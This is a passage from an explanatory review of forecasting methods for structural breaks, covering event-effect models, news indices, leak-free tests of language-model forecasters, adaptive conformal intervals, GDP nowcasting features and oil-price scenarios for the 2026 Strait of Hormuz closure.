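The donors improved all three forecasts, but the results depended heavily on which donors were used. The fund's 3.9% forecast used the 2012 US election and two events around the Brexit vote. Using three earlier US elections instead gave 1.5%, and using all six available events gave 2.8%.

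For ConocoPhillips, an oil producer, Wang and Eck also separated the donors into an oil-supply shock from 2014 and demand shocks from 2008. Adding the two estimated effects gave 33.18. Multiplying each effect by 0.9 gave 34.33, within 0.26 of the outcome, but Wang and Eck chose that factor themselves and present the result as a sensitivity check. Tests on many shocks would be needed to show that the method usually helps.

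### Taking event effects out and putting them back

Recurring events can distort forecasts in two ways. A recent promotion may raise the lags for a week with no promotion, and an upcoming promotion may be missing from the lags altogether. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, handle both with a model called Loki, which works in four steps:

1. Use the event calendar to estimate a response S(t) for every past and future date.
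2. Divide each past value by exp(S(t)) to remove the event's effect.
3. Forecast the adjusted series.
4. Multiply each forecast by exp(S(t)) to add the effects of scheduled events.

Suppose a shop sells 10 items on an ordinary day and 15 during a promotion, so that S is log(1.5), or 0.41. Removing the promotion's effect turns a history of 10, 10, 15 into 10, 10, 10. The forecast for tomorrow is 10 without a promotion and 15 with one, whereas repeating the last value gives 15 in both cases. Loki learns the responses and the forecasting model together, and the responses can begin before an event and continue after it.

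Zhu and colleagues compared Loki with 18 other methods on five datasets. The table shows the average absolute error, in standardised units, of Loki and the most accurate other method. The p-values come from a test of equal accuracy.

| Data | Best rival | Loki | Reduction | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing | 0.162 | 0.157 | 3.0% | 0.010 |
| Taxi flows in Beijing | 0.119 | 0.113 | 5.3% | 0.20 |
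| M5 retail sales | 0.102 | 0.096 | 6.0% | not available |
| Rossmann shop sales | 0.155 | 0.137 | 11.7% | below 0.001 |
| Bicycle rentals in Seoul | 0.331 | 0.324 | 2.2% | 0.85 |

Loki had the lowest error on all five datasets, but its advantage was statistically reliable only for ride-hailing and Rossmann. The M5 test had a single forecast date. Where the data included weather, models that accept future inputs received the actual future weather, so their errors are lower than they would be in practice.

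The Rossmann results also show that how a model uses an input matters. Loki's forecasting network had an error of 0.187 without event data. Feeding the events directly into the network reduced the error only to 0.182, while removing their effects and then restoring them reduced it to 0.137.

Loki depends on an accurate calendar. When Zhu and colleagues moved the Rossmann events by one or two days without retraining the model, its error roughly doubled. Deleting a tenth of the events raised the error by 22%.

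Loki suits holidays and promotions better than a first lockdown. It starts training with every response at zero, so an event type absent from the training data leaves the forecast unchanged. Its multiplier is also always positive, so it cannot reduce a positive forecast to zero when a shop closes.

### News as an index

News covers many more kinds of shock than an event calendar. One way to use it is to count articles. The economic policy uncertainty index, for example, measures how often newspapers use terms related to policy and uncertainty. Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, added four such indices to a Bayesian VAR, with monthly data from 1995 to March 2024. In simplified form, their model is

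y(t) = constant + effects of past values of y + G·x(t) + e(t),

where y(t) contains unemployment, inflation, the exchange rate, the short-term interest rate and the oil price, and x(t) contains the news indices for the same month.

A forecast for next year needs next year's news indices. Sengupta and colleagues suggest assuming a scenario for the indices or forecasting them with another model. But a model that forecasts an index from its own past has the same weakness as any other lag-based model, because the index usually jumps only when a war or crisis begins. A back-test that uses the indices' actual later values gives the model news that nobody had at the forecast origin.

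Their model had mixed results against 14 others. In two-year-ahead forecasts, it was the most accurate for oil prices in four of the seven countries and for inflation in two, while neural networks did best for interest rates in most countries. These comparisons do not measure the value of news, because the rival models could also use the indices. The tuning results give some indication of that value. One setting controls how far the indices can affect the forecast, and tuning set it to zero, the most restrictive value, in 11 of the 14 combinations of country and horizon.

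### Language models that read the news

A language model can read an article without anyone turning it into a number. Testing whether this improves forecasts is difficult because a language model's training data, like a pretrained forecaster's, may include the outcomes. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) notes that language models' forecast errors rise markedly when the test period falls after their training data ends. The later periods may also have been harder to forecast, but results from before the training cutoff are still weak evidence of forecasting skill.

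The most convincing tests therefore use data from after the model's training period. That study forecasts Google search interest, exchange rates and commodity prices up to March 2026, mainly with a model whose training data ends in December 2023. A newer model, whose training data might include some of the outcomes, writes advice for the forecaster. To prevent leaks, the advice may contain only general rules, with no variable names or outcomes, and the rules must work on periods the newer model has not seen. The final test data come from after every model's training period, and the researchers use them only once.

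*LEAF* (2026) is a benchmark that collects news and other event information for each forecast and keeps adding new test data so that it stays useful as models improve. *Nexus* (2026) used LEAF's data from after September 2025, including temperature and electricity series, and left out newer models because their training data overlapped with the test period.

Searching for news can also reveal the outcome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that date limits in search engines are unreliable because publishers update old articles and later events can affect how results are ranked. It recommends fixed monthly archives instead. *LEAF* limits its online searches to material dated no later than the forecast origin, so its protection depends on those dates being correct.

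Researchers disagree about how much written context helps forecasting. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) argues that earlier tests understated its value, and introduces a benchmark of real time series that controls for leaks. But the benchmark's context includes holidays and trends in related variables as well as events, so any improvement from adding context may not come from news of a break.

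*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) finds that more news can make language models' forecasts less accurate. It uses 500 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms, all from after the models' training periods. The models can read only articles that an automated crawler saved in the 60 days before the forecast. The researchers rely on the crawler's dates because publishers' dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 articles they checked broke the time limit.

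Repeated stories are one way extra news could do harm. Only 15% of the events in these questions happened. Suppose a report triples the odds of an event, raising its probability from 15% to 35%. If five newspapers print the same report and a model treats each copy as separate evidence, the probability rises to 98%. If the event does not happen, the squared error is 0.95, compared with 0.12 after reading the report once and 0.02 with no news.

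## Intervals and scenarios

Sometimes a forecaster cannot tell from the data, the calendar or the news when a break will happen. The forecaster can then publish a range that allows for one, or say what would follow if a particular event happened.

### Ranges built from calm periods

Forecasters usually build a prediction interval from a model's past errors. In the running example the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, so the 95% interval for next month is the forecast plus or minus 1.96. If all the past errors come from calm months, the interval reflects only how large errors tend to be in such months.

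The table shows how often the old equation's 95% intervals contain the outcome after each of two breaks. In one, the standard deviation of the disturbances rises from 1 to 4. In the other, the constant falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the mean from 10 to 5.

| Horizon | Interval | Coverage with larger disturbances | Coverage with the lower constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | ±1.96 | 38% | 83% |
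| 4 months | ±2.98 | 38% | 51% |
| 12 months | ±3.26 | 38% | 20% |

When only the disturbances have grown, making the intervals four times as wide restores correct coverage. After a location shift, widening works poorly because the interval is centred on the wrong value. Once the series has reached 5, the old equation forecasts 7.95 for four months ahead, with an interval from 5.0 to 10.9. The correct interval runs from 2.0 to 8.0. An interval still centred on 7.95 would have to run from 2.5 to 13.4 to cover 95% of outcomes, and its upper half would contain only 3% of outcomes.

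The risk of a future break affects forecast intervals most at long horizons. In the earlier example, a series has a 1% chance each month of falling by 40 and otherwise stays the same. An interval for next month can leave out the fall and still be right 99% of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one fall is 11%, so a valid 95% interval has to include it. A symmetric interval would then also include a rise of 40, which never happens. Reporting an 89% chance of no change and an 11% chance of a fall of 40 or more is more informative.

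The 1% is only a rough estimate because it is based on few past falls. Leaving those falls out of the data makes the estimate less reliable, as Lenza and Primiceri warned about the pandemic months.

### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by ranking past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. For a 90% interval, the forecaster finds the size that about 90% of past errors did not exceed and extends the interval that far above and below the forecast. The method assumes that the order of the errors carries no information, which is false after a break.

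In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which drops this assumption. It keeps a working miss rate a(t), the share of past errors that the interval leaves out, and updates it after every outcome:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g·(target − miss).

Here the target is the desired miss rate, "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and g sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target of 0.10 and g = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

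The next table shows one possible sequence after the constant in the running example falls from 2 to 0, which makes forecasts 2 too high on average. The forecaster ranks only the errors from before the break.

| Month after the break | Working miss rate | Interval | Error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64 | −2.5 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.92 | −2.1 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.58 | −1.6 | Hit |
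| 4 | 0.015 | ±2.43 | −3.0 | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | −1.8 | Hit |

Once the working rate is zero or below, the interval includes every possible value. It stays that wide until seven hits have raised the rate to 0.005. A smaller g makes an unlimited interval less likely but slows the response to a break. Adding the new errors to the ranking also widens the intervals.

The method has a long-run guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with breaks. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

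a(T+1) − a(1) = g·(T·target − number of misses).

The left side is bounded because the rate soon returns whenever it leaves the range from zero to one. The interval is unlimited and never misses when the rate is below zero, which raises the rate, and it is empty and always misses when the rate is above one, which lowers it. With these settings, the actual miss rate after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 19/T. This limit is one percentage point after 1,900 hourly forecasts, but about 16 points after ten years of monthly ones.

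The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. A method's intervals could miss the actual value in every month of a crisis and still meet the guarantee by containing it in enough calm months. The guarantee also does not limit the width of the intervals or shift their centre, so a forecaster still has to correct the bias separately.

It also cannot protect the first forecast after a break, because the working rate depends only on earlier outcomes. If the series drops by 4 without warning, the calm-period interval of ±1.64 misses 99% of the time. When forecasts are made four months ahead, the forecaster will have issued four forecasts for months after the break before seeing the first miss.

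### Which features improved estimates of US GDP

A model can also adjust its intervals through its own variance, as stochastic volatility models do. García-Albán and González-Astudillo (2026), in *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models*, a Federal Reserve study, tested this and three other features on nowcasts of US GDP growth. Their basic model uses 25 economic series and summarises their common movement in a single factor. They tested four additions:

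- **Dynamic heterogeneity** relates each series to both the current and the previous value of the factor, because some series react to the business cycle earlier than others.
- **Stochastic volatility** lets the size of the disturbances change over time.
- **Time-varying long-run growth** lets the trend rate of GDP growth drift.
- **An outlier adjustment** allows for an unusually large observation without raising the estimated volatility of other months.

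They estimated all 16 combinations and evaluated nowcasts for 2015 to 2024. To measure the effect of a feature, they compared the eight pairs of models that differed only in that feature and averaged the differences. They scored point forecasts by squared error and whole distributions by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a forecast puts more probability near the outcome. They used separate scores for forecasts of the tails.

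| Feature | Squared error | CRPS | Tail scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic heterogeneity | 16.8% lower | 7.6% lower | 6.2% lower at the 90th percentile |
| Stochastic volatility | Lower before the pandemic | Lower before the pandemic | Lower before the pandemic |
| Time-varying long-run growth | 13.3% lower, imprecise | No gain | 3% to 4% higher in the lower tail |
| Outlier adjustment | No gain | No gain | Over 20% lower in the upper tail, imprecise |

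The most useful feature, dynamic heterogeneity, is unrelated to crises. Stochastic volatility helped most in the calm years before the pandemic, though the evidence for it was weaker. Time-varying growth improved point forecasts most after the pandemic.

The outlier adjustment had no clear benefit for point or density forecasts even during the pandemic, and afterwards it made the upper-tail forecasts worse. One likely reason is that, like other outlier treatments, it discounted real information about the collapse in GDP. Any benefit is also hard to measure because there were few pandemic quarters.

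Stochastic volatility has the same limit as adaptive conformal inference. The estimated variance rises only after a large disturbance has arrived.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A scenario assumes an event and forecasts what would follow, without predicting when the event will happen. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, shows how much such a forecast depends on the assumption. Nearly 20% of the world's oil supply passed through the strait until military action began on February 28, 2026.

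According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026), oil flows through the strait averaged 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025. They fell to 14.9 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.9 million in the second, 77% below the late-2025 level. The fall was faster than the first-quarter average suggests. If flows were normal until the end of February, they averaged only about 2 million barrels a day in March.

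Even these lagged values are uncertain, because ships can switch off their tracking signals in dangerous waters. EIA warns that signals from the strait have been especially unreliable since the war began, so it often revises its estimates. A forecaster who fed the first published figures into a model might have treated ships as absent when they had only turned off their signals.

The next table shows EIA's monthly forecasts of the average 2026 price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, from the February through October editions of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The August price comes from S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026).

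| Outlook | Assumption about the strait | Brent in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 10 | No disruption | $58 |
| March 10 | Disruption lasts one month | $79 |
| April 7 | Conflict ends by the end of April, normal traffic in late 2026 | $96 |
| May 12 | Closed until late May, normal traffic later in 2026 | $95 |
| June 9 | Shipments resume in the third quarter, normal traffic in early 2027 | $95 |
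| July 7 | Reopening after a US–Iran memorandum of June 18, near-normal flows by the end of 2026 | $82 |
| August 11 | Severe constraints last through August | $87 |
| September 9 | Constraints last through 2026, most flows normal by the second quarter of 2027 | $91 |
| October 6 | Constraints last through 2026, but exports gradually rise | $96 |

In February, the EIA named a conflict affecting the strait as a risk but left it out of its forecast. By November the forecast was $97.44, and Brent had averaged $124 in October, according to *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti* from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

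These figures are conditional judgements that combine modelling with analysts' assumptions, so they do not test a lag-based model. In EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026), the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, explained that it could not run its model without assuming how long the closure would last. The agency also had no earlier reopening to learn from.

The forecasts for the third quarter depended heavily on the assumption. In June, with the strait still closed, EIA expected Brent to average $101. In July, after the memorandum, it expected $74. Attacks on tankers then resumed, and in August it raised the forecast to $85, as Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions* reported. Based on the monthly averages in EIA's later outlooks, the actual average was about $96.

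The July forecast was $22 too low. The error could come from EIA's model of how prices respond to a closure, from its assumption about oil flows, or from both. To separate them, an analyst would have to rerun the July model with the actual path of oil flows. Any error left after the rerun would come from the model, and the difference between the original error and that one would come from the assumption.

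EIA also kept moving the reopening date back, which is not necessarily a sign of bias, even though it resembles the productivity forecasts' repeated return to an old mean. If a closed strait has a 25% chance of reopening each month, the expected wait is four months. If it is still closed three months later, the expected wait is still four months, so a forecaster using the correct probability would have moved the expected date back by three months.

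A forecast that assumes a single date for the strait's reopening hides the range of possible prices. Suppose Brent will average $80 if the strait reopens soon and $120 if it does not, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The expected price is $96, which neither scenario produces. A refinery planning its fuel purchases needs both prices and both probabilities.

### One shock in 2022 and 2025

When the war began, an obvious comparison was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A linear VAR with constant variance is badly suited to that comparison, because in such a model a given shock always has the same effect. In the AR(1), for example, a shock of −4 lowers next month's expected value by 3.2 whether the series starts at 10 or at 14, and the spread of possible outcomes is the same in both cases.

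*Multivariate uncertainty and distributional transmission* (Schröder, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, uses a model with several regimes, or states of the economy. Each regime has its own dynamics and size of disturbances, and current economic conditions determine how likely each regime is. A shock can therefore change the probability of a bad outcome as well as the average forecast.

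Suppose, for example, that inflation varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point in a calm regime and 3 points in a turbulent one. The chance that inflation is at least 3 points above average is then 0.1% in the calm regime and 16% in the turbulent one.

| Starting conditions | Chance of the turbulent regime, before and after the shock | Chance of very high inflation, before and after |
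| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 10%, 20% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Fragile | 40%, 70% | 6.4%, 11.1% |

The same shock adds 1.6 points to the risk in good conditions and 4.7 points in fragile ones.

Schröder applied the geopolitical shock of January 2022, during the build-up to the invasion, to conditions in the euro area and the United States in January 2022 and December 2025. The risk of stagflation (weak growth with high inflation) rose less from the 2025 starting point. By then inflation had largely moderated and supply disruptions had eased.

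This result applies to a shock the size of the one in 2022. It does not show that the 2026 war would do less damage, because closing the strait could be a larger shock or a different kind of shock. The model's regimes also come from past data, so it has no separate regime for conditions that have never occurred.

### When oil stocks run out

*Fueling Inflation Risks* (Baumeister, Clark and Huber, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the closure drains the world's oil stocks. Stocks can replace lost supply only until they run out, and a linear model cannot represent this well. Suppose losing 100 million barrels raises the price by $5 when tanks are full and by $20 when they are nearly empty. A linear model fitted mostly to months with ample stocks would estimate an effect of about $5 and apply it even when tanks are nearly empty.

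Their model therefore adds a flexible part to a VAR:

y(t) = A·x(t) + G(x(t)) + e(t).

The list y(t) contains seven monthly series, including the inflation-adjusted price of Brent, fuel consumption and oil stocks in developed countries. The inputs x(t) are 12 lags of each series, and the data start in 1975. A holds the linear effects. G is a sum of 250 small regression trees for each series, so low stocks can have a different effect from high ones. The variance of the disturbances changes over time.

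Baumeister and colleagues imposed a path for oil stocks:

1. From the end of February 2026, stocks fall in a straight line for four months to their record low, set in February 1977.
2. They stay there for 12 months.
3. They regain half of the loss over the next six months.
4. After that, the model determines them.

The researchers then simulated the other series month by month, replacing the model's own value for stocks with the imposed one. They repeated this many times to get a distribution of outcomes. In the median simulation, Brent stays just below $100 until June 2026, approaches $150 by the end of the year and peaks at $166 in mid-2027. The probability of a price above $200 rises from 8% to 28% during 2027. US consumer inflation peaks near 4.8% in December 2026, and two years after the war began it has an 86% chance of exceeding the Federal Reserve's 2% target.

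The scenario gives a price of $140 for October 2026, and the actual price was $125. This is weak evidence for the model, because events did not follow the scenario. Brent averaged about $84 in July, after the June memorandum, and rose again after attacks on tankers and a Saudi pipeline. Baumeister and colleagues present the scenario as a worst case to prepare for, not a forecast. They estimated the model on data available in February 2026 but designed the stock path after governments had announced the release of emergency reserves in March.

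The evidence from ordinary forecasts is better. From January 2020 to February 2026, the model outperformed a VAR with stochastic volatility and two versions of a forecast that repeats the last value.

The flexible part still has the range limit of all regression trees, and the imposed low is at the edge of the training data. Those data include stocks that low only in the 1970s, and never after such a rapid fall. If the price response steepens in a way not seen in any earlier shortage, the flexible part will miss it too.

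Another historical relation in the study has already proved unreliable. To convert oil prices into US petrol prices, Baumeister and colleagues used a rule that each extra dollar per barrel adds 2.5 cents per gallon. From their February figures of $70.89 for Brent and $2.89 for petrol, the rule gives a petrol price of $3.97 when Brent is at $114. According to the EIA, Brent averaged $114 in September, but petrol averaged $4.35. The rule holds refining margins constant, but they had risen.

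### Comparing scenarios across models

A forecaster can also run several models on each scenario. In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pass inputs and results between 16 existing models of oil, gas, shipping and the wider economy. All the figures came from the 16 models, and analysts approved each stage. The table shows the rise in the oil price in five scenarios, estimated with a Federal Reserve oil model.

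| Scenario | Rise in the oil price | Models run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short closure, contained conflict | 54.8% | 8 |
| Long closure, contained conflict | 60.5% | 11 |
| Short closure, wider conflict | 58.3% | 16 |
| Long closure, wider conflict | 51.8% | 5 |
| Destruction of Gulf infrastructure | 48.4% | 5 |

The scenario with the greatest economic damage did not have the largest price rise, so a planner who looked only at oil prices would misjudge which scenario was worst. Agreement between models could also mislead. Four models reported the same figure for the third scenario, 58.3%, only because three of them used the fourth's output. Two shipping models run separately estimated the loss of shipping capacity at 31.2% and zero.

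Scenarios can also be built without time series. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, used a table of trade between industries in 87 economies. They cut most of the seaborne trade through the strait, let buyers and sellers find some new partners, and traced the remaining shortages from one industry to the next. In their scenario, a sustained closure removed production worth about 2.8% of world GDP. The loss was still at least half as large if pipelines around the strait carried some of the oil. South Korea lost about 10% of its GDP because its refineries and power plants depend on Gulf fuel.

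This model uses no lags, so an outdated mean cannot bias it. It depends on estimates of how easily firms replaced lost suppliers in earlier disruptions. Veetil and Vemmarath say their figures are not forecasts, because the figures leave out emergency reserves and the savings that high prices encourage. Their model shows which countries are most exposed to a closure, whenever it happens.
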